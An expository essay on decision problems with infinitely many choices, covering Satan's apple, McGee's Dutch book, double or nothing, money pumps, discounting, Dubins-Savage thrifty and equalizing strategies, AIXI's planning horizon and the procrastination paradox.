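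Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the case. The pieces of the apple are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the whole. Each piece has a utility equal to its size, and expulsion has a utility of −10. The first n pieces together have a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, while the whole apple, with expulsion, has a utility of 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, the first piece gives her an extra 1/2 and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and the first piece still gives her an extra 1/2. Taking it therefore dominates refusing it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, when refusing every piece would have given her 0.

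Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve has to decide on all the pieces at once, the error is in the step from "taking this piece is better whatever else I do" to "I should choose a list that includes this piece". The step is valid in finite cases. Suppose your green trousers go better with every combination of your other clothes than any other trousers do. You have finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This proof doesn't work for Eve because she has no best list. She can improve any finite list by adding a piece, and every infinite list is worse than taking nothing. She should choose a long finite list, since even ten pieces give her 0.999.

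The limit treatment does badly here if we apply it to the number of pieces. When Satan offers only N pieces, Eve should take all of them, and the value of doing so tends to 1 as N grows. Taking every piece is therefore the best policy for every finite N, but it is disastrous if the pieces never run out. Eve's penalty does not occur in any finite version of her problem, so studying larger versions would never reveal it. In Pollock's wine problem, by contrast, never opening the bottle is worth nothing even when there is a deadline, however early.

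### One piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the next 30 seconds later, the next 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. What Eve should do at each offer depends on how that choice affects her later ones.

If she can bind herself irrevocably to a plan, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. She is then in the same position as when she chose a complete list. If she cannot bind herself but believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it.

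The case is difficult when Eve is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later choices. Whatever she does later, taking this piece gives her more apple. An ordinary intention to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece she will have the same reason to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires Eve to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled.

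They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about her interests. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he does best by recommending that she take piece 37, and the others reason the same way. The argument relies on causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, can lead to a different recommendation. If the advisors think alike, a refusal by advisor 37 is evidence that the others will refuse too.

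The power to bind oneself has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that a tiny chance of slipping would ruin Eve's plan. Suppose that after she resolves to stop, she has a one in ten million chance of taking any given later piece, independently of the others. The expected number of slips among N later pieces is N divided by ten million, which grows without bound as N increases. With probability 1, she takes infinitely many pieces.

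In other cases an agent can succeed without binding. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". Arntzenius and colleagues hold that this is irrational only if Fred could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start and did not. They do not believe that a series of choices can be irrational if each choice is rational.

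### Whether binding excuses the theory

Meacham agrees that Eve would be better off if she could bind herself, but he denies that this excuses a theory that requires her to ruin herself when she cannot. He calls the view he opposes the "Binding Principle": if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against it.

On Meacham's interpretation, an agent who can bind herself has an extra option at each point, which leads straight to the outcome of any plan she chooses. Strength of will alone would not help, because an agent who always follows standard decision theory and always carries out her plans could only plan to do what the theory recommends at each step. For Eve, that means taking the piece every time.

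But adding options creates a different problem, since some agents don't have them. Meacham compares the principle with a defence of causal decision theory in a case where Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As soon as the man leans towards one city, the other looks safer. If he has a coin whose toss Death cannot predict, he can use it to escape this instability and improve his chances. But a man without such a coin still needs advice, and so does an Eve who cannot bind herself.

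The standard theory could be excused if no other theory could do better, so Meacham constructs a rival, "cohesive decision theory". Under this theory, an agent evaluates complete strategies by her initial beliefs and utilities, then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in her present situation. Where no strategy is best, Meacham allows any strategy within a tiny margin of the supremum. Eve may then stop after some finite number of pieces, as she would have bound herself to do if she could.

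This permits Eve to stop but does not require her to. For any piece, however late, some finite strategy within the margin includes it, so Eve could take every piece without ever making a choice that all the acceptable strategies rule out. Meacham notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, because they require an agent to stop if she has already planned or committed to stopping. He also admits that cohesive decision theory has strange results of its own. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys, even though she expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

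To follow a plan to take only finitely many pieces, Eve has to give up a crumb of apple at the millionth piece, and this sacrifice doesn't rule out any of her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues think the sacrifice is therefore irrational. Meacham's rival theory can recommend it because the theory evaluates the whole strategy. The disagreement is about whether decision theory should evaluate acts or strategies, and the example doesn't settle it because each side can explain the result the other finds absurd.

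### McGee's bets

Satan's apple involves no chance, but in 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published a series of bets with a similar structure, which he called an "airtight Dutch book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The following version is from Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. All amounts are in units of utility.

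| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

In every other case the bet pays nothing. The loss on bet n is 3 × 2^(n−1) − 2, and the gain is 3 × 2^n − 3. The gain is always one more than twice the loss, and it is half as likely. If the loss is L, the expected value of the bet is therefore

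−L/2^n + (2L + 1)/2^(n+1) = 1/2^(n+1).

Every bet is favourable, and the first N together are worth

1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2^(N+1) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 2^(−N),

which tends to 0.5.

Suppose the agent accepts all the bets. If the first tails comes on toss 1, the agent loses 1 unit on bet 1. If it comes on a later toss n, the agent wins bet n − 1 and loses bet n. The loss on each bet is 1 unit more than the gain on the previous bet (4 against 3, 10 against 9, 22 against 21), so the agent again loses 1 unit overall. The agent avoids this loss only if the coin never lands tails, which has probability 0. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, the agent loses 1 unit on the first bet even then, so the loss is certain.

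The expected value therefore tends to 0.5 as the agent accepts more bets, but the complete set is worth −1. The combined outcome of the first N bets explains this difference of 1.5 units. If tails appears within the first N tosses, the agent loses 1 unit. If tails first appears on toss N + 1, the agent wins bet N and has no further bet to lose.

| Bets accepted | Chance of losing 1 | Prize on the last bet | Chance of the prize | Expected value |
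|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 21 | 1 in 16 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | about 99.9% | 3,069 | 1 in 2,048 | about 0.4995 |
| 20 | about 99.9999% | 3,145,725 | 1 in 2,097,152 | just under 0.5 |
| All | 100% | none | none | −1 |

The last prize contributes

(3 × 2^N − 3)/2^(N+1) = 1.5 − 1.5 × 2^(−N)

to the expected value. Its probability tends to 0, but its size grows so fast that its contribution tends to 1.5. The other outcomes contribute −(1 − 2^(−N)), which tends to −1. When the agent accepts infinitely many bets, there is no last bet and no last prize, so only the −1 is left. In the two-ticket lottery, a growing loss disappeared from the infinite version. Here a growing gain does.

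Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a version with larger stakes, in which each bet has an expected value of 1. The first N bets have a combined expected value of N, but taking all of the bets still guarantees a loss of 1 unit.

### Whether utility must have an upper bound

McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Someone with unbounded utility who can face infinitely many bets has, in his words, "no rational plan of action".

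A bound on utility removes the Dutch book. Suppose no total gain can be worth more than 1,000 units to the agent. The first eight bets together are still worth about 0.498, and their top prize is 765. Adding the ninth would raise the top prize to 1,533, which would count as only 1,000. The nine bets together would then be worth about −0.02, so the agent should refuse the ninth. As more bets are added, the probability of winning the top prize shrinks to 0. Because the prize can count for at most 1,000, its contribution to the expected value also shrinks to 0, so the expected values of the finite sets now tend to that of the infinite set.

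Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion, arguing that if the infinite set of bets has a different value from the limit of the finite sets, the right decision about the infinite set can also differ from the limit of the right decisions about the finite ones. An agent with unbounded utility can accept a huge finite number of bets and decline the rest. There is no best number to accept, but the same is true in a game where a player receives whatever amount they name, and nobody concludes from that game that we must stop caring about larger amounts. Yudkowsky adds that bounding utility changes what the agent values, so that at some point it would prefer a 50 per cent chance of an enormous good to a 49.99 per cent chance of an incomparably larger one.

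This goes beyond Jaynes's rule, which Yudkowsky otherwise defends. Under the rule, the infinite set of bets has no value apart from the limit of the finite sets, so nobody could compare −1 with 0.5. Yudkowsky is inclined to doubt that infinite sets exist, but thinks an agent should be prepared for a universe in which they do.

In the comments, Krishnaswami objects that this gives up the reason for maximising expected utility. We can be sure that a series of choices by expected value leads to a good overall result only if the expected value of the whole series equals the sum of the expected values of its parts. Bounding utility guarantees this equality for McGee's bets. Krishnaswami says that without a bound, Yudkowsky neither chooses by expected utility nor objects to being Dutch booked.

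Krishnaswami's objection is overstated if the agent chooses the whole set of bets at once. Expected utility ranks accepting all the bets (−1) below accepting none (0), and ranks both below accepting only the first few. The agent goes wrong only by adding up the bets' separate values and treating the total as the value of the set. The objection is better supported if the bets arrive one at a time. Bet n adds 1/2^(n+1) in value whether the agent accepts only the first few other bets or all of them. As with the apple, accepting it is better in both cases, so an agent who cannot influence later choices has a reason to accept every bet.

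Some sets of bets have no expected value even when all the bets are accepted together. Yudkowsky complains that the odd-numbered bets seem to be worth 1/3 and the even-numbered ones 1/6, yet both sets together are worth −1. But the 1/3 comes from adding each bet's loss and gain before moving on to the next bet. If we add the possible results toss by toss, the contributions of the odd-numbered bets are −0.5, 0.75, −1.25, 1.3125 and so on, and the running total never converges. Krishnaswami replied in a comment on *Trust in Bayes* that when such a series is split in two, the parts need not add up to the original. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that sets like these have no expected value, and see no need for the theory to rank them.

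### Losses without unbounded utility

Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that McGee's bets have little to do with unbounded utility. Each bet can be divided among many people, so that each of them risks only 1 dollar for a possible gain of more than 2. The bet is then favourable for every one of these people, even if their utility is bounded, but together they are certain to lose a dollar. The same can be done without chance. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on stand in an endless line, and each friend n gives n dollars to friend n − 1, everyone ends up a dollar richer. If the line stopped at friend N, that friend would lose N dollars, exactly enough to pay for everyone else's gains, but an endless line has no last friend to take the loss.

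The running total must therefore have a bound, and bounding each separate bet is not enough. Lopez-Wild makes this precise with a theorem by the statistician David Freedman. Suppose we allow an infinite set of bets only if, however events turn out, the running total stays within some fixed range and settles down to a definite result. A Dutch book is then possible against an agent only if the agent's probabilities violate countable additivity. This condition excludes McGee's bets, because their prizes grow without limit.

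It does not rule out another Dutch book from the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues. God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks they are all equally likely. For each planet n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that pays him 1/2^n dollars if God does not pick that planet and loses him 2 dollars if God does. Gabriel gives each planet an infinitesimal probability, so every bet looks favourable. If he accepts them all, he loses 2 dollars on one bet and wins less than 1 dollar in total on the others.

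With only 1,000 planets, bet n is favourable if 0.999/2^n is greater than 2/1,000. That holds only for the first eight bets, so Gabriel should refuse the other 992. Doubling the number of planets makes about one more bet favourable. Each bet is favourable once there are enough planets, but no number of planets makes all the bets favourable.

Lopez-Wild concludes that a Dutch book like this one reveals irrationality, because Gabriel could avoid it by giving the planets countably additive probabilities, but that McGee's doesn't, because no probabilities protect an agent against it. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that infinite Dutch books never reveal irrationality. The usual argument that they do relies on the assumption that anyone who finds each bet in a set favourable must also find the whole set favourable. This assumption fails for infinite sets of deals that involve no chance, since Eve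 finds each piece of apple favourable but not the whole apple. Arntzenius and colleagues see no reason to keep it for bets.

Satan's apple also shows that bounding the total value does not solve every problem of this kind. None of Eve's possible results is worth more than 1 or less than −10, yet accepting every piece still ruins her. An agent with bounded utility can also lose everything by postponing a reward forever, as Yudkowsky points out in reply to McGee.

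### Double or nothing

In a much simpler game, the possible gain also grows as its probability shrinks towards zero. A player repeatedly stakes everything on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Heads doubles the stake and tails loses it. Butler (2019) notes that each dollar bet returns 1.20 dollars on average, so a player who maximises expected money should bet everything on every round.

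| Rounds played | Expected value of a stake of 1 | Chance of still having it | Amount held after winning every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 60% | 2 |
| 5 | about 2.49 | about 7.8% | 32 |
| 10 | about 6.19 | about 0.6% | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 38.3 | about 0.004% | 1,048,576 |

*Optimal Betting Strategies and The Kelly Criterion* shows that the probability of ruin after n rounds is 1 − p^n, where p is the chance of winning a round. This probability tends to 1 as n grows, so never stopping leads to ruin, as in the earlier game where heads tripled the player's holdings.

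The expected value after 20 rounds is a correct average, but it appears only in a very large group. About one player in 27,000 wins every round and ends with over a million units, which is about 38 per player when averaged over all 27,000. For a fixed number of rounds, the average per player tends to the figure in the table as the number of players grows. If the number of players is fixed and the number of rounds grows instead, everyone eventually loses everything. As with Jaynes's array, the result depends on which number grows first.

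A gambler can avoid ruin by following the Kelly criterion, which in this game means betting 20 per cent of the current total on each round. After 12 heads and 8 tails in 20 rounds, this gambler has about 1.5 times the original stake, while someone who bets everything each round has nothing. *The Kelly Criterion* quotes Kelly's reason for the rule, which was that the logarithm of the gambler's wealth adds up from bet to bet, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He did not base the rule on the idea that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. The rule describes what almost always happens in a long game, but it doesn't show that a player whose stake is already in units of utility should bet less than everything, because betting everything still has the highest expected utility for any fixed number of rounds.

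Some people accept that conclusion. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the second Earth added as much value as the first. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After 20 rounds, the expected number of Earths is about 1.49, and the chance that any Earth is left is about 1 in 700,000.

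A player who decides one round at a time has to predict their own later decisions. If they will stop after this round, playing it is worth 1.2 and stopping now is worth 1, so they should play. If they will never stop, playing is worth 0, so they should stop now. The player therefore cannot consistently follow a rule of always playing or always stopping, because expecting to follow either rule in later rounds gives them a reason to break it now.

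### Preferences that form an infinite circle

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats Satan's apple as another example of the discontinuity at infinity seen in the wine problem. A plan is the limit of a sequence of plans if, for each choice, all the plans from some point in the sequence onward agree with it. The plans "take the first n pieces" have the limit "take every piece", because for any given piece, all the plans from some point onward include taking it. The values of the finite plans tend to 1, but the limit plan is worth −9.

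| Case | Accept the first n offers | Accept every offer | Does bounding utility help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trumped | n more days in Heaven than in Hell | endless Hell | No |
| Rouble Trouble | 9n roubles | no roubles | No |
| Satan's apple | 1 − 1/2^n | −9 | No |
| McGee's bets | 0.5 − 0.5 × 2^(−n) | −1 | Yes |
| Double or nothing | 1.2^n | 0 | Yes |

A bound on utility helps in the last two cases because only the expected value jumps there. The agent's winnings from the first n offers converge to what it gets by accepting them all, however the coin lands. In the other three cases, the outcome itself jumps, and bounding the agent's utility doesn't change that.

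Eve prefers taking one piece to taking them all, two pieces to one, three to two, and so on. The limit of this sequence of improvements is taking every piece, the plan she ranked lowest. Bartha, Barker and Hájek compare this with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which many philosophers regard as clearly irrational. Eve's preferences form a circle only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Such a circle would be impossible if the value of a limit plan always equalled the limit of the plans' values, because rising values cannot tend to a number below the first one.

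The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, only to end up where they started with less money. Someone could do the same to Eve. Suppose she initially plans to take every piece. A trader charges her 1 unit to switch to taking only the first piece, which improves her position by 9.5. He then charges 1/8 for adding the second piece, which is worth 1/4 to her, then 1/16 for the third, which is worth 1/8, and so on at ever shorter intervals. Each trade leaves her better off, but at the end she is back to taking every piece, faces expulsion, and has paid 1.25 units.

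Bartha, Barker and Hájek see no obvious defect in Eve's preferences. They consider whether she could avoid the loss by binding herself, if she had the power to, or by revising her expectations about her own choices as she deliberates. In one model of such deliberation, Eve stops revising only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it, and she may end up certain that she would take them all. They conclude that if these solutions fail, being open to a money pump does not show that preferences are irrational, and money-pump arguments are invalid.

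*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends money-pump arguments. In its example, a trader offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades. You can refuse at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every trade, you have to return it all and pay a little extra. Suppose rationality required you to accept every trade. At the first one, you could then predict that accepting it would lead you to accept all the others and end with a loss, so you should refuse. Rationality therefore cannot require you to accept them all.

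Gustafsson grants that you must give up some sure benefit, since wherever you stop, one more trade would have been better. He distinguishes this from exploitation, which means paying for something you could have kept for free. He tentatively advises keeping what you had at the start. A plan to stop after a particular number of trades is arbitrary, and you would have no reason to follow it when you reached that number. If you can randomise, you might do better by refusing each trade with a small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, you accept 999 trades on average and are almost certain to stop eventually. But when it is time to stop, you may be tempted to randomise again.

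This solves "Trumped" and double or nothing if a refusal ends the offers, but it does not solve Satan's apple, because Satan keeps offering pieces whatever Eve does. If she predicts that she will take infinitely many of the later pieces anyway, refusing the first piece loses her half the apple and does not keep her in the Garden.

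## Acting over an unending future

An endless series of offers can consist only of chances to wait for more utility. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky imagines giving someone 0.50 units of utility and offering to trade it for 0.75 the next day, 0.875 the day after, and so on. An agent who stops on day n gets 1 − 1/2^n units, and an agent who never stops gets nothing.

As with the ever-improving wine, no day is best. The wine's owner could simply pick a day, but an agent with an unending future usually needs a general rule for how far ahead to look and how much weight to give later rewards. In this problem, that rule determines whether and when the agent stops.

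### Last days, discounts and averages

Suppose the agent has a last day, T. Waiting always raises the payment, so the agent stops on day T and receives 1 − 1/2^T. With 10 days it gets about 0.999, and as T grows the payment tends to 1. But the best plan includes waiting on day 1 if T is at least 2, on day 2 if T is at least 3, and so on. The best plans therefore converge to waiting every day, which is worth 0.

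This result depends on what we hold fixed as T grows. If we compare fixed plans, as with the wine, stopping on any given day ranks above never stopping. If we instead find the best plan for each T and take the limit of those plans, we get "never stop". Jaynes's rule allows both procedures, since both calculate with finite futures and take the limit last. The first is safer because we always check what a plan is worth before recommending it.

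Discounting avoids the need for a last day. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment on day n counts for 0.9^n of its size:

| Stop on day | Payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | about 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.875 | about 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | about 0.615 |

The agent stops on day 3. Waiting one more day after day n adds 1/2^(n+1) to the payment, but discounting reduces the payment's value by a fraction equal to 1 minus the discount factor. The gain halves every day while the loss hardly changes, so the agent stops as soon as the loss is larger. With a factor of 0.99 it stops on day 6, and with 0.999 on day 9.

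As the discount factor approaches 1, the stopping day gets later without bound, so the limit of these plans is again "never stop". The agent does well with any factor below 1, but it has no best plan without discounting.

The average reward per day has the opposite fault. An agent that stops on day 3 has averaged 0.875/T after T days, which tends to 0 as T grows. The average for every other stopping day also tends to 0, and never stopping gives an average of exactly 0. An agent that cares only about the long-run average is therefore indifferent between all the plans, including never stopping. At each finite T the averages still rank the plans correctly, and the ranking disappears only when we replace the averages with their limits.

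Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and an agent could likewise plan a fixed number of days ahead. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows how such a moving horizon can fail in a similar problem, where the agent gets (k − 1)/k for first taking a certain action in step k. In Yudkowsky's offer, an agent that considers only today and tomorrow plans on day 1 to stop on day 2, because 0.75 is more than 0.5. On day 2 it compares 0.75 with 0.875 and plans to stop on day 3. It postpones stopping in this way every day, so it never stops.

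| Rule | Day on which the agent stops | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Last day 20 | 20 | about 0.999999 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 3 | 0.875 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 6 | about 0.984 |
| Discount factor 0.999999 | 19 | about 0.999998 |
| Two-day moving horizon | never | 0 |
| Long-run average | any day or never | anything from 0 to just under 1 |

The constant discount factor doesn't cause such changes of mind. If stopping on day 3 is the agent's best plan on day 1, it is still best on day 3, because the relative weights of any two future days stay the same.

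### Preserving value and collecting it

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found a general condition that explains why the waiting problem has no best plan. They worked with the weaker, finitely additive probabilities that de Finetti favoured. Sudderth carried their result over to standard probability theory in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972).

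The condition uses the attainable value, V*, which is the supremum of what any strategy could achieve from the agent's present position. At the start, the sum of what the agent has collected and what is still attainable is just V*. No action can raise the expected value of this sum, because V* already takes the best possibilities into account, but a poor action lowers it.

A strategy is *thrifty* if the expected size of the account never falls, and *equalizing* if, in the long run, the agent collects what the account contains. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) states both conditions as equations. Let Λ be the limit of the account's expected size under a strategy, V the value of that strategy, and V* the optimal value. The strategy is thrifty if V* = Λ and equalizing if Λ = V. It is optimal, meaning that V = V*,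 if and only if it is both.

In the waiting problem, V* is 1 on every day before the agent stops. Never stopping is thrifty because waiting leaves V* at 1, but it is not equalizing because the agent never collects anything. Stopping on day n is equalizing because the agent collects all the remaining value, but it is not thrifty because stopping lowers that value from 1 to 1 − 1/2^n. No strategy meets both conditions, so none is optimal.

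A strategy's total shortfall, V* − V, has two parts. The agent wastes V* − Λ of the value through its actions, and it preserves the remaining Λ − V but never collects it.

| Strategy | Wasted | Never collected | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on day 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stop on day 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1,023/1,024 |
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: stop on day 3 if heads, never if tails | 1/16 | 1/2 | 7/16 |

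If there is a last day T, a strategy can meet both conditions. The attainable value is 1 − 1/2^T, waiting until day T preserves it, and stopping on day T collects it. With a discount factor of 0.9, never stopping is no longer thrifty, because an agent who waits on day 3 gives up 0.875 for at most 0.9 × 0.9375, or about 0.844. Whenever rewards are bounded and the discount factor is constant, the value left uncollected after n days approaches zero as n grows, so every thrifty strategy is optimal. In *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), every strategy is also equalizing, so thriftiness is the only condition to check.

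Chatterjee and colleagues study problems such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision. They prove that a best policy exists under several assumptions, including that the flight must end in finite time, either at the destination or in a collision. Without that assumption, a pilot might circle safely forever, never landing even though each lap preserves the chance of landing later.

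*Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) gives an example in which accepting a longer wait improves the odds of success. At each turn, a gambler chooses a positive whole number n, then reaches the goal with probability 1/2^n, is ruined with probability 1/3^n, and otherwise stays put. If the gambler always chooses 1, the chance of reaching the goal before ruin is 60 per cent. If the gambler always chooses 10, the chance is about 98 per cent, but the wait averages about 1,000 turns. As n grows, the chance of eventually reaching the goal tends to 1, but in the limiting gamble the gambler always stays put and never reaches it.

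In Hill's problem the gambler has to return to the goal infinitely often. A gambler who always uses the same n is eventually ruined with probability 1. A good strategy must move to larger and larger values of n, using each for roughly 2^n turns, so that the total risk of ruin stays small. The limit of good strategies is worthless here too, because every good strategy uses gambles that come ever closer to doing nothing.

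### The horizon of a universal agent

The same difficulty appears in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon m. No computer could run it. Hutter wanted to define ideal behaviour with as few arbitrary choices as possible, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* identifies the horizon as the only important one left.

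One way to avoid choosing a finite horizon m is to make the horizon infinite. An agent with finitely many possible actions always has one that is best for arbitrarily large values of m, and Hutter considers a model that takes such an action at every step. In the waiting problem, waiting on day n is best for every m greater than n, so this agent never stops waiting.

In an example from Hutter, an agent can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives nothing. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. A longer-lived agent can spend a larger share of its life on holiday, but its holiday begins later. An agent with an infinite horizon works for ever and gets no reward. Hutter summarises the result as "immortal agents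 are lazy", even though the agent in this example never takes a holiday.

Ranking policies by average reward favours a good policy in this case. The agent could work for 1 day and take 1 off, then work for 2 and take 4 off, then work for 3 and take 9 off, and so on. After 10 rounds it has spent 87.5 per cent of its days on holiday, and after 100 rounds about 98.5 per cent. The share tends to 1, the highest possible average, whereas working for ever has an average of 0. This policy is therefore optimal by long-run average, but the best policies for finite lifetimes don't converge to it. Hutter still rejects the average as a general standard, because an agent could waste any finite number of days at the start without affecting it.

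He is also dissatisfied with a constant discount factor. If the agent has a fixed probability of surviving each day, discounting by that probability gives the correct expected reward. Otherwise, the factor introduces an arbitrary time scale. Half of the total weight falls within the first 7 days if the factor is 0.9, and within the first 69 if it is 0.99. For any such scale, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. An agent learning which of two slot machines pays better may settle permanently on the worse one, because the benefits of further testing come too late to count for much.

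Hutter therefore considers discounts that make an agent more farsighted as it ages. If a reward on day k of the agent's life has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then on day k half of the remaining weight lies within the next k days. He compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. The weight of a reward depends on its date, not on how far away it is, so the agent doesn't change its mind as time passes.

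In the waiting problem, this agent's choice depends on its age. If the offer begins on day 1 of the agent's life, stopping at once has a weighted value of 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 and waiting a day has 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.125, so the agent stops and gets 0.5. If the offer begins on day 100, the weights fall much more slowly, and the agent waits until the fifth day of the offer, when it gets about 0.97.

Hutter prefers a discount based on the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the number k. Under this discount, the distance the agent looks ahead grows faster than any computable function. He was unsure whether a large enough horizon would make these details unimportant or whether they would be a central problem for any planning system. He conjectured that the infinite horizon works correctly in environments where the effects of actions are not spread too widely over time, which excludes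 the case of the agent that saves up its holidays.

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the conditions more precise but does not remove the choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over complete histories of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that any two histories have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. They warn of a case much like the waiting problem, in which an agent gets 1 − 1/t, without discounting, for first taking a particular action at step t. They note that the agent should clearly take the action eventually, but that taking it one step later is always better.

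In the waiting problem, continuity fails at the history in which the agent never stops. This history has a utility of 0, but other histories that agree with it for the first million days have utilities close to 1. If the problem has a discount factor of 0.9, histories that agree for the first 50 days can differ in utility by at most about 0.005, so continuity holds. Continuity also fails in Satan's apple. The theorem requires that the agent have finitely many possible actions at each step, so it does not apply to an agent who may name any number.

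Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Its utility function is discontinuous, for the same reason as before, but pressing the button on day 1 is optimal.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from a constant discount factor to other discounts that fall at least as quickly. It defines the horizon as the number of steps until only a chosen fraction of the remaining weight is left, and requires the horizon to stay below a fixed bound throughout the agent's life. For a fraction of 1 per cent and a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is always 44 steps. For the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon at step k is 99k, which grows without bound, so the extension does not cover Hutter's increasingly farsighted agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a specified horizon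 or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions. AIXI's optimality is therefore relative to a horizon that someone else has to supply.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can postpone an action forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky, and later Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, studied this problem in agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors.

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some time, and any day is as good as any other. Each day it looks for a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone; otherwise, it presses the button. The agent knows that tomorrow's version will follow the same rule, and it trusts whatever that version proves. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Either way, somebody will press the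 button later, so today's agent has its proof and leaves the button alone. The agent reasons the same way every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

In Dubins and Savage's terms, leaving the button alone is thrifty, because success is still attainable the next day, but leaving it alone for ever is not equalizing. Unlike the waiting problem, this problem has optimal plans, and the agent fails to follow one because it has proved something false. In the waiting problem, an agent can keep waiting for a larger payment without holding any false belief.

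The paradox disappears if there is a last day, T. The agent on day T has no successor, so it cannot prove that a later agent will press the button, and it presses the button itself. The agent on day T − 1 can therefore correctly rely on it, and the same reasoning, applied backwards, justifies every earlier agent's trust. As T grows, the button is pressed later and later, without limit. If there is no last day, the backward reasoning has no starting point, because each agent's trust depends on the next agent's trust.

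Designers can't solve the problem just by making an agent less trusting. Martin Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If each agent may fully trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system, in the simplest constructions the trust runs out after a fixed number of successors. If the trust never weakens, the agents may keep putting off pressing the button. Discounting helps because pressing today is then worth 1, while relying on tomorrow's agent is worth at most 0.9. But it does this by changing the goal from pressing the button "at some time" to pressing it "as soon as possible".

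### Comparing endless streams

In the problems so far, the agent eventually collects something or fails to. Economists more often compare policies that produce some utility in every period, without end. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) points out that the difficulty of an infinite future can arise even if we are only uncertain how long the future will last. Suppose that the world has the same chance of ending each year, and that we think this chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 per cent. Every possible chance above 0 gives a finite expected duration, but the average of those durations is infinite. If we exclude chances below one in a million, the average is about 920 years, and each time we lower that cutoff by a factor of ten, the average rises by about 230 years.

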